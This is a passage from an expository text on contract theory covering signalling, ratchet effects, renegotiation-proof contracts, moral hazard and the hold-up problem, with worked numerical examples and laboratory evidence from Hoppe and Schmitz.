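Li rules out this equilibrium with the Intuitive Criterion, a test Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this test, the investor should not attribute an unexpected offer to a borrower who would lose by making it no matter what the investor believed. Suppose a borrower unexpectedly offers 19%. The most the investor would lend at that rate is 0.19. A weak borrower would default and earn 0.28, less than the 0.3 she gets already. A strong borrower would repay and could earn 0.154 instead of 0.1. The investor should therefore conclude that the borrower is strong and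 lend 0.19, so strong borrowers will abandon the 50% offer.

Li proves that only one outcome passes the test. In it, every borrower offers 9.2% and earns 0.083, as if she were known to be weak. The same result holds in a more general model, in which the principal wants the other side to do more, but the more the other side does, the more tempted the principal is to renege. Proof that some borrowers are stronger than others therefore helps only those it distinguishes from the weakest. If a rating agency sorts borrowers into bands, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest in her band.

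The result depends heavily on how the investor interprets an unexpected offer. If strong borrowers all moved to 19%, an offer of 50% would identify a borrower as weak and earn her only 0.033. Weak borrowers would then offer 19% as well, and that offer would no longer show that a borrower was strong. An investor who anticipated this would lend only 0.084, and strong borrowers would earn 0.068, less than they started with. The Intuitive Criterion leaves out this response by weak borrowers. Without the criterion, many other equilibria remain, including the one at 50%.

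Li also assumes that the parties deal only once, that the borrower's wealth is her only secret, and that a default cancels the promised terms. Li notes that earlier work on repeated relationships, by Halac and others, found the opposite, that a principal's private information does affect the best contract. An employer who wants a reputation for leaving piece rates alone is closer to those models than to a one-off loan.

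### Do people hold back?

In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper and colleagues tested the ratchet effect in China, where some participants had dealt with it at work. Students and experienced managers played a game between firms and planners. In the pooling equilibrium, productive firms imitate unproductive ones to avoid a harder target. Play moved towards this equilibrium only gradually and never fully reached it. Multiplying the payments by five made people play more strategically at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers helped the managers play more strategically but made little difference to the students. People evidently have to learn to hide their ability, so the theory describes experienced workers better than new ones.

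Competition can remove an agent's reason for hiding how productive it is. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when a firm and a worker could deal only with each other, and almost none when there was competition in the labour market. This fits Laffont and Tirole's model, in which an efficient firm gains nothing by proving itself because its outside opportunities don't depend on its performance. But if rival employers can see that a worker is productive, an employer who raises her target too far will lose her.

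How much workers hold back also depends on how employers measure output. In an experiment by Cardella and Depew, participants did a real task instead of choosing effort from a list. They held back when the employer judged them individually, but much less when it judged the group as a whole, because one person's restraint then does little to keep the target down. The ratchet effect returned when workers could talk and agree to slow down. Cardella and Depew also consider that people who hold back get less practice and so may be less productive later, which most models leave out.

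The effect is harder to find in company records. Targets often rise after a good year, but this alone doesn't show that anyone is punished for performing well. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study based on nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, argues that earlier tests can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. It proposes asking instead whether good performance makes managers think their next target is more difficult. A sales manager whose market has grown by 10% may well get a target that is 10% higher but no harder to reach, and would then have no reason to sell less this year to avoid it.

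## Long-term contracts that can be changed by mutual consent

The low-cost firm in the previous section hides its cost because the buyer would use that information against it later. A long-term contract can protect the firm. Suppose the future counts for twice as much as today (δ = 2), and the buyer offers 10 for the job today and 2 from then on, provided the firm stays for the whole contract. A firm with a cost of 2 makes 8 today and nothing later. It would also make 8 by pretending that its cost was 6 and being paid 6 later, so it is willing to accept. A firm whose cost really is 6 would gain 4 today and then lose 8, so it turns the offer down, whereas under short-term contracts it would have taken the 10 and left.

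The two sides can change such a contract only if both agree. The buyer would like to tell firms that it will never hire anyone who turns the offer down. Pretending to have a high cost would then be pointless, and the buyer wouldn't need to pay low-cost firms the extra 8. But turning the offer down again reveals a cost of 6, so both sides would agree to drop the ban and trade at that price.

### The renegotiation-proofness principle

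Neeman and Pavlov (2013) credit Dewatripont with the renegotiation-proofness principle, which makes such contracts much easier to study. Under this principle, if the parties can reach an outcome by signing a contract and then renegotiating it as they expected, they can also reach it with a contract that they never renegotiate.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, argue that any outcome the parties can reach by renegotiating a contract can also be reached with a contract they won't renegotiate. Suppose the parties sign contract A, and everyone expects the principal to replace it with contract B. If they sign B at the start instead, the contractor behaves in the same way, because he expected B anyway. The principal also has no reason to replace B with a third contract C. C would have to be better for the principal and at least as good for the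 contractor, whatever the contractor privately knows or has done. But then the contractor would also have accepted C in place of A, and the principal would have offered C instead of B.

Economists can therefore look for the best contract among those that nobody would want to change. Renegotiation may still be common in practice, since signing another contract and revising it into that one works equally well.

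Fudenberg and Tirole point out that the argument relies on the principal making the offers. According to Neeman and Pavlov, some more general settings have no renegotiation-proof mechanism.

It also assumes that the parties can put the revised terms into the original contract without changing anything else. This assumption may fail if renegotiation is costly, the case that Brennan and Watson (2013) study in *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation*. In the earlier example, the supplier finishes on time because lawyers would charge 50 to release its deposit of 100. If the parties avoided the lawyers by agreeing at the start to split the deposit after a late job, the supplier would recover 50 and would finish late. For the supplier to finish on time without renegotiation, the contract itself would have to waste the 50 after a late job.

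Drafting can be expensive too. If it costs 5 to write a clause for some mishap in advance and 50 to negotiate one afterwards, a mishap with a 1% chance is cheaper to leave out. Some clauses also can't be written in advance. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) consider parties who can't describe future circumstances well enough for a court to verify which ones have occurred, and who may therefore be unable to include the terms they will eventually want.

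### Why the parties may prefer not to know

A buyer who offers 10 today and 2 later learns every firm's cost immediately. If 60% of firms have the low cost, the buyer earns 12.8 on average. Under the plan from the previous section, which pays every firm 6 today and offers only 2 later, the buyer earns 13.6 and isn't tempted to revise the plan, because it has learned nothing about the firms' costs. With full commitment, the buyer would earn 14.4. So the long-term contract lets the buyer learn the firms' costs immediately, but the buyer would rather wait.

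Dewatripont (1989) found that information revealed by a labour contract creates the same temptation to renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin illustrate the problem with the example of a firm that insures itself against bad times. The insurer can see how many people the firm employs but not how profitable it is. To collect a payout, the firm must employ fewer people than would be efficient, which would be too expensive for a thriving firm. Suppose a two-year contract requires these job cuts in both years. The first year's cuts prove that times are bad, and both sides would then like to restore the jobs in the second year. But if a thriving firm expects this, one year of job cuts may cost it less than the insurance pays.

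If the second year matters enough, the best contract has thriving firms sometimes cut jobs in the first year, so the insurer can't be sure which firms are in trouble. The insurer could offer to restore jobs in the second year, but it would have to pay the thriving firms more to stop them from claiming the improved terms, so it doesn't change the contract.

Dewatripont and Maskin describe two other ways to protect the contract from renegotiation. One is to prevent the firm from changing its employment after the first year, which leaves nothing to renegotiate. This rigidity is useful as long as the firm's circumstances stay the same, but it becomes costly if they change. The other way is for the insurer not to monitor the firm in the first year. The parties may therefore leave easily available information out of a contract on purpose.

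Dewatripont and Maskin's example of a bank loan shows how the number of lenders can matter. A bad project needs 1 in each of two years and returns, say, 1.5 at the end, so nobody should start it. But once the first 1 has been spent, lending another 1 to get 1.5 is sensible. A bank with plenty of money will therefore refinance bad projects, and people with bad projects will apply. If the first bank has run out of money, refinancing is less likely, because the borrower needs a second bank, which knows less about the project and expects the first to take advantage of this. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could help explain why centralised economies kept so many unprofitable enterprises alive. But when money is spread among many lenders, they also turn away good projects that take a long time to pay off.

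With a long-term contract that both sides can revise by mutual consent, the principal should do at least as well as with a series of short-term contracts, because she could always sign a contract that covers only the first period. She should do no better than with full commitment, because renegotiation can't improve on a complete contract.

The renting example from the earlier sections illustrates the ranking. The good is worth 3 in total to 60% of users and 1 to the rest, and δ is 0.9.

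| What the owner can sign | Her approximate profit per user |
|---|---|
| A long-term contract that nobody can revise | 1.8 |
| A long-term contract that both sides can revise | 1.09 |
| A series of short-term contracts, over a long horizon | 1 |

The middle figure is what she would earn by selling the good while remaining free to cut its price. Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988) identified this close relationship between revisable long-term contracts and Coase's problem. A user whose contract guarantees him the good forever at a fixed total price has in effect bought it. The owner can't raise his rent without his consent, so he can safely reveal that he values the good highly. But she can't keep the good from everyone else, because she and they would later agree on a lower price. Laffont and Tirole's 1990 study of procurement draws a similar link to a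 monopolist who sells several units of a durable good to each customer.

The gain from a long-term contract can also be zero. In the buyer's example, short-term contracts also earn 13.6. If renegotiation is costly, a long-term contract may be worse. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2015), in *Short-Term, Long-Term, and Continuing Contracts*, consider two parties who will certainly want to trade this year but may not want to next year. If they sign a two-year contract, they have to renegotiate it if they no longer want to trade in the second year, whereas with a one-year contract they have to negotiate a new one to continue trading.

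In *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships*, Poitevin and Beaudry (1993) find that a contract's final terms may still be distorted even when the parties can renegotiate infinitely many times before carrying it out. But the standard outcome of signalling models, in which good types separate themselves from bad ones with as little distortion as possible, never survives renegotiation. For example, a founder might keep a large and risky stake in her company to convince investors that it is sound. Once they are convinced, both sides would like her to sell more of it, so a founder with a bad company could imitate her and expect to sell later too.

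### Paying for effort that has already been made

Fudenberg and Tirole study a secret that the contractor creates himself by choosing how hard to work, whereas so far his secret has been something he knew from the start. The principal can revise the contract after the contractor has done the work but before anyone knows whether the project has succeeded. Executives and defence contractors are often in this position, because the results of their decisions may take years to appear.

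In a numerical example of their model, the project succeeds with a probability of 75% if the contractor works hard and 25% if he takes it easy. Success is worth 20 to the principal. The contractor's utility from a payment of w is √w, so he dislikes risk. Working hard lowers his utility by 2, and taking it easy lowers it by 1. He accepts the job if his expected utility is at least 0.

If the principal can commit, she pays 6.25 for success and 0.25 for failure, which the contractor values at 2.5 and 0.5. His expected value is 2 if he works hard and 1 if he takes it easy. After the cost of effort, he gets 0 either way, so he is willing to work hard. The principal then pays 4.75 on average and earns 10.25.

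Once he has worked hard, the risk serves no purpose. He would be just as happy with a guaranteed payment of 4, which would save the principal 0.75. Both gain from any guaranteed payment between 4 and 4.75. But a contractor who expects a guaranteed payment of 4 won't work hard, and will end up with 1 instead of 0. The principal therefore can't make it certain that he will work hard.

The principal can get the contractor to work hard some of the time. Suppose the contract lets him choose, after making his effort, between a certain payment of 1 and the risky payments of 6.25 and 0.25. He takes the risky payments if he has worked hard. If he hasn't, both options are worth the same to him, and he takes the certain payment. When the principal considers revising the contract, she can't tell whether he has worked hard.

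She could still offer a hard worker a little more insurance. Raising the payment for failure to about 0.42 and cutting the payment for success to about 6.00 would leave him as well off as before and save her 0.14. But the risky option would then attract a contractor who had not worked hard, unless she raised the certain payment from 1 to 1.21. With small changes like this, she saves at most about three-quarters as much on a hard worker as she adds to an idle one's pay. She therefore leaves the contract unchanged as long as the chance that he worked hard is no more than 4/7 (about 57%).

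In equilibrium, the contractor works hard with exactly that probability, and the principal earns 7.57, compared with 10.25 under full commitment and 4 if the contractor always took it easy. Fudenberg and Tirole show that the contractor needn't deliberately choose his effort at random in the proportion that suits the principal. If contractors differ slightly in how much they dislike hard work, and the principal can't see the difference, those who mind it less will work hard and the rest won't.

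The principal can sometimes increase her profit by offering the contractor more than he needs to accept the job. If success is worth 100 instead of 20, she can offer 12.25 for success and 2.25 for failure, or a certain payment of 4. These terms make it more expensive to buy off an idle contractor, so she can resist renegotiating even when the chance of hard work is 73%. Her profit rises from 50.4 to 53.2. Whether overpaying him helps depends on his attitude to risk, and for many standard ways of describing that attitude, it doesn't.

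If the model is right, executives who have made long-run decisions should be able to choose between safe and risky pay. Fudenberg and Tirole report that many could convert bonuses into stock options, and that 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had option plans in 1980. They call this a casual impression. Tax rules or managers' bargaining power might also explain these facts.

The result also depends on who proposes the revision. As Wickelgren (2003) notes in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, Ma and Matthews found that the full-commitment outcome can still occur if the contractor makes the offer. One reason is that if he asks for a guaranteed payment, the principal may conclude that he did not work hard and refuse to pay him as if he had.

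Attar and colleagues claim that even when the principal makes the offer, a better-designed contract solves the problem completely. Their contract lets the contractor secretly report that the principal has tried to renegotiate. A coin toss then makes his original terms either better or worse, and he learns the result in secret.

In the example, the coin could change the payment for success from 6.25 to either 12.25 or 2.25, while the payment for failure stays at 0.25. Suppose the contractor has worked hard and the principal offers him a certain payment of 4. He reports the offer. If the coin raises the payment for success, he rejects the offer and keeps the improved terms, which cost her 9.25 on average. If the coin lowers it, he takes the 4. Her attempt to save 0.75 therefore raises her expected cost from 4.75 to 6.63. She could offer less, but he would accept only if the offer beat his worsened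 terms, and her expected cost would still be at least 5.4. She does better to leave the contract alone, so the contractor can work hard without expecting to be insured afterwards.

Without an offer to fall back on, the contractor gains nothing by reporting falsely, because the coin toss is as likely to hurt him as to help him. The principal must not see the report or the result of the toss before she makes her offer, or she could adjust the offer to them. But both must become provable when the parties carry out the original contract. Attar and colleagues show how a program on a blockchain could do this by storing encrypted messages and opening them later. The contractor must also be unable to prove his report early, which may be hard to ensure if he holds the key. If he could show that he had given up the coin toss, the principal could safely offer him insurance again.

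### Contracts meant to impress a rival

People also sign contracts to influence outsiders. For example, a firm may promise its workers high severance pay to keep a competitor out. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, finds that such a contract cannot deter the competitor if the firm and its workers have the same information, but can if one of them has private information.

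Suppose that after a competitor enters, the firm would gain either 10 or 4 from being released from the severance terms, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The workers could find equally good jobs elsewhere, so they lose nothing by releasing it. The firm would always pay 4 for its release but would pay 10 only half the time, which gives the workers 5 on average, so they ask for 10. Half the time, then, the firm refuses and keeps its workers and its high output. If the competitor would gain 3 against a smaller firm and lose 5 against a full-sized one, it expects to lose 1 by entering, so it stays out.

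Private information usually makes it harder for people to reach good agreements. Here that is an advantage, because it stops the firm and its workers from reaching an agreement that would encourage the competitor to enter. But the example assumes that the workers make only one offer. If they could follow a refusal with a lower price, they would have the same difficulty as Coase's seller.

Gerratana and Koçkesen find that a contract can also survive if one of its parties can't see what the rival did. Suppose a proposer can offer a responder either 1 or 3. The responder would accept either, so the proposer offers 1. Now suppose a friend promises to pay the responder 1 if she refuses. She then gains nothing by accepting 1 and can credibly refuse it, so the proposer offers 3, she accepts, and the friend pays nothing.

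If the proposer offered only 1 anyway, the responder and her friend would like to revise their deal so that she accepts the 1 and the friend pays her 0.5 instead of 1. But the friend can't see the proposer's offer. A responder who had been offered 3 would make the same request, and the friend would then lose 0.5 for nothing. So the friend refuses to revise, and the threat stands. If the friend could see the offer, they would revise the deal and the proposer would offer 1.

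This doesn't work in every game. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, the second player would want to revise the contract so that she could take an action she would never want to take if the first player had behaved as she hoped. She can pay the third party a little more for permission. The third party agrees because it gains regardless of what the first player did, so the threat fails.

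All this assumes that the rival can at least see the original contract or work it out. In the earlier example, two firms produce at no cost and face a price of 2 minus total output. If neither has a special contract, each produces 2/3 and earns 0.44. If the owner of firm 1 publicly signs a contract that rewards her manager for producing 1, firm 2 does best to produce 0.5, and firm 1 earns 0.5.

This fails if firm 2 can't see the contract. If firm 2 produced 0.5, firm 1's owner would secretly want her manager to produce only 0.75, which would earn 0.56. Firm 2 foresees this and produces more, so both firms end up back at 2/3. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite a general result by Katz from 1991 that hiring someone to play a game doesn't change its set of Nash equilibrium outcomes when rivals can't see the contract. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating,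 though it may include threats that nobody would carry out. Koçkesen and Ok later found that a secret contract that nobody can revise may make such threats believable, so secrecy alone doesn't remove every strategic effect.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard showed in 1995 that a public contract may matter even if the owner and manager can secretly revise it, provided the manager later learns something private, such as the firm's costs, and can then quit. Without these conditions, the public contract seems no better than a secret one, because firm 2 has no reason to believe the version it has seen. When they hold, whether the contract matters depends on how each firm's choices affect the other's profit and how the other wants to respond.

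The public contract could matter through the manager's pay. If firm 1's manager can hide low costs, its owner may cut output to avoid overpaying him. But if the public contract already guarantees him generous pay, any secret revision must leave him at least as well off, so cutting output saves her less. Firm 2 can therefore expect firm 1 to produce more, even though it can't see the final contract. A public promise of low pay would not have this effect, because the manager would agree to a secret raise.

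## How bargaining after the fact discourages investment, and contracts that help

Most of the problems in the previous section arose because one party knew something the other didn't. Renegotiation can also discourage investment when both parties have the same information.

Suppose a seller can spend an amount i on tooling that fits only one buyer's product. The tooling lowers the cost of filling the buyer's orders by 12√i. The spending is observable but not verifiable: both parties can see it but can't prove it to a court, so no contract can require a particular amount. The buyer and seller agree on a price only after the seller has paid for the tooling. By then the buyer knows that the seller's costs have fallen and bargains for a lower price, so the two split the saving equally.

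The buyer and seller together gain from more spending on tooling until an extra unit of money saves only 1. At spending i, an extra unit saves about 6/√i, which falls to 1 at i = 36. The tooling then saves 72, for a net gain of 36. But the seller keeps only half the saving, 6√i, so its return on an extra unit is about 3/√i, and it stops spending at i = 9. The tooling then saves 36, for a net gain of only 27, of which the buyer gets 18 and the seller gets 9.

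The buyer would earn 36 instead of 18 if the seller spent the efficient amount, so it would be willing to pay for this in advance. But the seller would keep the money and still spend 9, because the payment doesn't change what the seller gains from spending a little more.

This is the hold-up problem. It arises because the seller can't recover the money and the tooling is of little use to anyone else. A seller with a general-purpose machine could take it to another buyer.

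### Ownership as a remedy

Klein, Crawford and Alchian drew attention to the problem in 1978. In their best-known example, Fisher Body made car bodies for General Motors with dies that fitted only GM's cars. When demand rose sharply in the 1920s, Fisher Body supposedly used GM's dependence on it to charge more, and GM bought the company in 1926. Coase disputed this account in 2000. Williamson argued more generally, in books published in 1975 and 1985, that firms can't write contracts that provide for everything, so a firm that fears hold-up may prefer to make a part itself.

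Grossman and Hart asked in 1986 what a merger changes, since the people in a merged firm can still bargain opportunistically with each other. They answered that an asset's owner can decide how to use it whenever the contract doesn't specify its use, so ownership affects the default outcome.

Suppose the seller owns the tooling, which is half as useful for other customers' products. Without a deal, the seller could still gain 6√i by using the tooling for those customers. A deal with the original buyer adds 6√i, which they split equally, so the seller keeps 9√i. It then spends 20.25, and the net gain rises from 27 to 33.75. The seller never takes the tooling elsewhere, because the two always reach a deal.

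The buyer may also invest. Suppose it can spend j on adapting its product to the tooling, for a return of 4√j, and could get half of that return with another seller if it owned the tooling. The two investments produce a net gain of 30.75 if the buyer owns the tooling and 36.75 if the seller does. The seller should own it because its investment matters more.

Hart and Moore extended the argument in 1990 to several people and assets. They concluded that assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. If one person owns a locomotive and another owns the only track that fits it, neither can use their asset without the other's agreement, so ownership protects neither of them. Giving both to one person improves that person's outcome if bargaining fails, without worsening the other's.

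Ownership doesn't fully solve the problem in the example, because the tooling is worth less elsewhere and the buyer still invests too little. Williamson objected in 2000 that this approach focuses on investments made before the bargaining and neglects the waste that can occur afterwards. The parties in these models always reach an efficient deal, while real parties may spend months arguing over one.

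### Planning for renegotiation

In 1988, Hart and Moore formally modeled why parties with incomplete contracts invest too little. Several economists replied that the parties could plan for renegotiation, an approach known as renegotiation design. A party's final payoff is its default outcome plus its share of the gains from renegotiation. A contract can influence both, and the aim is to give each investor the full return on the last dollar it invests.

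If only the seller invests, a contract can solve the problem by giving the seller all the bargaining power. Suppose the contract lets the seller make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller can then keep the entire saving from the tooling, so it spends 36. The buyer can charge the seller for this right when they sign the contract.

If both parties invest, they can't both have all the bargaining power. Chung's 1991 solution uses the default outcome to motivate one party to invest and bargaining power to motivate the other. Suppose the buyer will need either 2 units or 10, with equal probability, and any extra units are worthless to it. The seller's tooling saves 2√i on each unit, or 12√i on average, as before. The buyer can spend j on unloading equipment that saves it 2√j on every unit delivered, whether or not it needs the unit.

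The contract specifies 6 units at a fixed price and gives the seller the right to make a final offer once both parties know how many the buyer needs. The seller collects the whole gain from changing the quantity, so it gets the full return on its tooling and spends 36. The buyer always ends up as well off as if it had received the 6 units, so its equipment is worth 12√j to it, and it also spends 36.

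This scheme works only if a court will order delivery of the 6 units when the buyer rejects the offer, and the parties then stop negotiating. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, doubt that the parties would stop. If the buyer needs 10 units and the court orders 6, both parties would still gain by trading the other 4. A buyer who expects a share of that gain will reject the seller's offer. The right to make a final offer therefore depends on a commitment not to renegotiate, which the parties were assumed to be unable to make.

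Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, show that ordinary bargaining with alternating offers can produce the same division of bargaining power. The party that loses more from delay is under more pressure to agree. A contract can create this pressure by making one party deposit a large sum, which it gets back without interest once they settle. For example, at 5% interest a year, a deposit of 100,000 costs a buyer about 14 for each day that the talks continue. The buyer still doesn't have to accept terms worse than the original contract, because a court would enforce delivery.

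This scheme requires the court to enforce both the delivery and the penalty for delay, but Edlin and Reichelstein point out that courts might refuse to enforce such penalties. Like Chung's scheme, it also assumes that the parties don't renegotiate after a court has ordered delivery.

Nöldeke and Schmidt argue in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (1995) that the parties don't need any such design if a court can verify whether the seller delivered. Hart and Moore had assumed that when a trade fell through, a court couldn't tell whether the seller had failed to deliver or the buyer had refused the goods. If the court can tell, a contract can let the seller choose whether to deliver and set a different payment for each choice.

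Suppose a contract for a single unit pays the seller 10 in any case and another 40 if it delivers. Delivery turns out to cost the seller 50, and the unit is worth 70 to the buyer. The seller won't deliver for 40, so the buyer raises the extra payment to 50 and gains 20. If instead delivery costs 30 and the unit is worth only 15, the seller would make 10 by delivering. The buyer therefore pays the seller another 10 not to deliver, which is better for the buyer than paying 40 for something worth 15.

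In both cases the seller gets the same payoff as it would under the original option, and the buyer gets all the gains from renegotiation. The buyer therefore earns the full return on any investment that raises the value of the unit. The seller benefits from lower costs only when it would deliver under the original terms. A larger extra payment makes that more likely, so the parties can set its size to give the seller the right incentive. But this depends on a bargaining procedure in which the buyer concedes only as much as it has to. If the seller could hold out for half of the 20, the incentives would be different.

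### A fixed quantity that balances two errors

Edlin and Reichelstein wanted a contract that would work even if the parties shared the gains from renegotiation. They drew on legal research by Shavell in 1980 and Rogerson in 1984, who had found that the usual remedies for breach make people invest too much rather than too little, because the remedies protect the return on an investment even when nobody turns out to need the goods.

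Suppose the buyer needs either 2 or 10 units, and the parties split any gains from renegotiation equally. They sign a contract for 6 units, at a price high enough that the seller would go to court to enforce it. If the buyer needs 10, the seller keeps the full saving on the first 6 units but only half the saving on the other 4. The seller therefore keeps 16√i of the 20√i that the tooling saves, and Edlin and Reichelstein call the 4√i that goes to the buyer a "holdup tax".

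If the buyer needs only 2 units, the seller is still entitled to make and sell all 6, so the buyer pays it to cancel the other 4. The tooling would have added 8√i to the seller's profit on those 4 units, so the seller can demand more for cancelling them. But the tooling also reduces the cost that the pair avoids by not making them, and the seller bears half of that reduction, or 4√i. The seller therefore gains 4√i on units that nobody makes, plus the real saving of 4√i on the 2 units that the buyer takes. Edlin and Reichelstein call the gain on the cancelled units a "breach subsidy".

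The tax and the subsidy cancel out on average, so the seller keeps 12√i and spends 36, although the contract does not cover tooling. A contract for 10 units would provide only the subsidy. The seller would then keep 16√i on average and spend 64, and the net gain would fall to 32.

In this example, the parties don't need to know who will bargain better. A seller that can claim more than half of the gains loses less to the tax but also gets less of the subsidy, so 6 units is still the right quantity. The same contract gives the buyer the right incentive to invest in unloading equipment. Edlin and Reichelstein prove that the average efficient quantity gives both parties the right incentives if they always split the gains in the same proportions and each investment saves the same amount on every unit.

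To enforce the contract, a court only has to observe delivery and payment, but it must be willing to order the parties to carry out the contract, a remedy known as specific performance. Courts more often award expectation damages, which let a party cancel if it pays the other party's lost profit. To calculate that profit, the court also has to know or estimate the other party's costs or the value that party placed on the goods.

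Expectation damages can still lead to efficient investment if only the seller invests. The buyer can now cancel without the seller's consent, and the damages give the seller the full profit on the cancelled units. This makes the subsidy larger, so the parties have to specify fewer units, about 4.67 in the example. But if the buyer also invests, no quantity leads both to invest efficiently. The buyer gets no subsidy when it cancels, so it invests efficiently only if the contract covers all 10 units, and the seller would then invest too much.

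Edlin and Reichelstein observe that a contract for half a table might give the right incentives even when the buyer will want either a whole table or none. If a court wouldn't enforce a contract for half a table, the contract could instead require a whole table in some circumstances and none in others. These circumstances can be unrelated to whether the buyer wants a table, as long as a court can verify them and they have the right probability.

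These results weaken the case for ownership as a remedy. If only one party invests, a simple contract is enough, without a merger. If both invest and courts won't order specific performance, a merger may help, because headquarters can order its divisions to deliver. Edlin and Reichelstein cite a 1993 study by Meurer, which found that firms are most likely to settle disputes between divisions this way. They also acknowledge that merging has drawbacks, such as the difficulty of motivating the people who run the divisions.

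### When the investment benefits the other party

In all these examples, the investment directly benefits the party that makes it. The results change if the seller's investment makes the product better for the buyer. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) calls this kind of investment cooperative.

Suppose the seller's tooling makes each unit the buyer needs worth 2√i more but doesn't affect the seller's own costs. Without a contract, the seller gets half of this improvement when they bargain over the price. It keeps 6√i on average, so it spends 9, as before. With a contract for 6 units at a fixed price, the buyer already has a right to those units and keeps the whole improvement on them. The seller can bargain for a share only if the buyer needs 10 units, and then only on the last 4. It keeps 2√i on average, so it spends 1. A contract for fewer units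 would reduce investment less, but the seller invests most with no contract.

Hausch and Che find that contracting has no value when investment is cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. The problem can also arise with option contracts, not only contracts for a fixed quantity, as in a game that Hoppe and Schmitz used in a 2011 experiment. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out the game's predictions in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*.

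A seller can adapt a unit for a buyer at a cost of 8. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer without the adaptation and 22 with it, so adapting it creates a net gain of 4. It is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but a court can't verify it. If either party declines to take part, both get 0. Unless a contract settles the price, the buyer names one and the seller can only accept or refuse. The seller is assumed to accept a price of 0.

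The table gives the seller's payoff first and then the buyer's.

| Contract | Seller adapts | Seller doesn't adapt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | No adaptation |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7, 7 | 15, −5 | Buyer won't sign |
| Option at 15, with no other sale possible | 7, 7 | 0, 0 | Adaptation |
| Option at 15, open to renegotiation | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | No adaptation |

Each prediction comes from working backwards. Without a contract, the buyer offers 0 for the unit whether or not the seller has adapted it, because the seller has no other use for it. The seller would therefore lose 8 by adapting the unit, so it chooses not to.

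With a fixed price, the sale goes ahead automatically at 15. The seller gets 15 either way and saves 8 by not adapting the unit. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it refuses to sign. Both get 0, which is worse than having no contract. A price below 10 would persuade the buyer to sign, but the seller would still have no reason to adapt the unit.

The third contract gives the buyer an option to buy at 15 after seeing the unit, and the parties can never trade if the option lapses. The buyer therefore pays 15 for an adapted unit, since it would otherwise go without something worth 22, but not for an unadapted one. The seller earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts.

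But if the buyer let the option on an adapted unit lapse, both parties would still want to trade, and the fourth contract lets them. The buyer turns down the option and offers 0, and the seller accepts because the 8 spent on adapting can't be recovered. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt, so the renegotiable option does no better than no contract. Human players adapt much more often than this reasoning predicts.

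The outcome is extreme because the buyer can name the price, but an equal split would lead to the same choices. Without a contract, an adapted unit would then sell for 11 and an unadapted one for 5. The seller would earn 3 by adapting and 5 by not adapting. The renegotiable option doesn't help, because the buyer would rather pay 11 than 15.

If the seller could name the price, it would adapt without any contract, since it would earn 14 instead of 10. Renegotiation design can therefore still help when only one party invests, if the contract can give that party the bargaining power. An option at 15 would then do harm, because it would cap the price of an adapted unit at 15 and leave the seller with 7, while an unadapted unit would still earn it 10.

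Timing may also protect the option from renegotiation. Suppose the unit is scenery for a single performance, and the option lasts until the curtain goes up. If the buyer lets it lapse, there is no time left to agree on another price. The seller can refuse a low offer for adapted scenery, because the buyer will pay 15 at the last minute rather than go without. If the seller hasn't adapted the scenery, the parties may still renegotiate, but with an equal split the seller gets only 5, less than the 7 it earns by adapting.

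The law could help too, depending on how courts measure damages. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (Che and Chung, 1999) finds that expectation damages induce no cooperative investment. They compensate the seller for the profit it would have made under the contract, and adapting the unit doesn't raise that profit. Reliance damages, which reimburse what the seller spent in reliance on the contract, can lead to efficient investment if the parties can renegotiate.

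In the example, suppose the buyer has agreed to pay 15 but can break the contract by paying reliance damages, and the parties split any later gains equally. If the seller has adapted the unit, breaking the contract would cost the buyer 8 in damages and another 11 to buy the unit, so the buyer prefers to pay 15 and the seller earns 7. If the seller hasn't adapted the unit, the buyer owes no damages and can get it for 5. The seller therefore adapts, because it earns 7 rather than 5. But the court now has to verify that the seller spent 8 on the adaptation, which Hausch and Che assume it can't do. If it could, the parties might as well agree that the buyer will pay for the adaptation.

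Evans (2002), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, questions how these models treat bargaining. If the parties can keep making offers indefinitely, the bargaining may have several equilibria, and which one they play can depend on what the seller did earlier. For example, both might expect a price of 15 for an adapted unit and close to 0 for an unadapted one. The seller would then adapt, even under a simple contract that the parties are free to renegotiate. This makes Hausch and Che's result less of an obstacle, but investment now depends on the parties sharing an expectation about how they will bargain. If the buyer expected to get an adapted unit for 5, the seller would lose 3 by adapting it.

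## Whether people and language models invest as hold-up theory predicts

In the adaptation game from the previous section, a seller can spend 8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, included this game in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. In the experiment, 236 pairs played the game once each under the four contracts described earlier, with the amounts in euros.

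Yao and colleagues give the following counts, taken from the original manuscript. The counts cover all pairs, including those in which someone declined to take part or sign.

| Contract | Prediction | Pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | No adaptation | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | Buyer won't sign | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option at 15, with no other sale possible | Adaptation | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
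| Option at 15, open to renegotiation | No adaptation | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

Only the result for the non-renegotiable option is close to the prediction. Many sellers adapted without any contract, and some did so under a fixed price, even though they would have received 15 whether or not they adapted. Still, investment was lowest under the fixed price.

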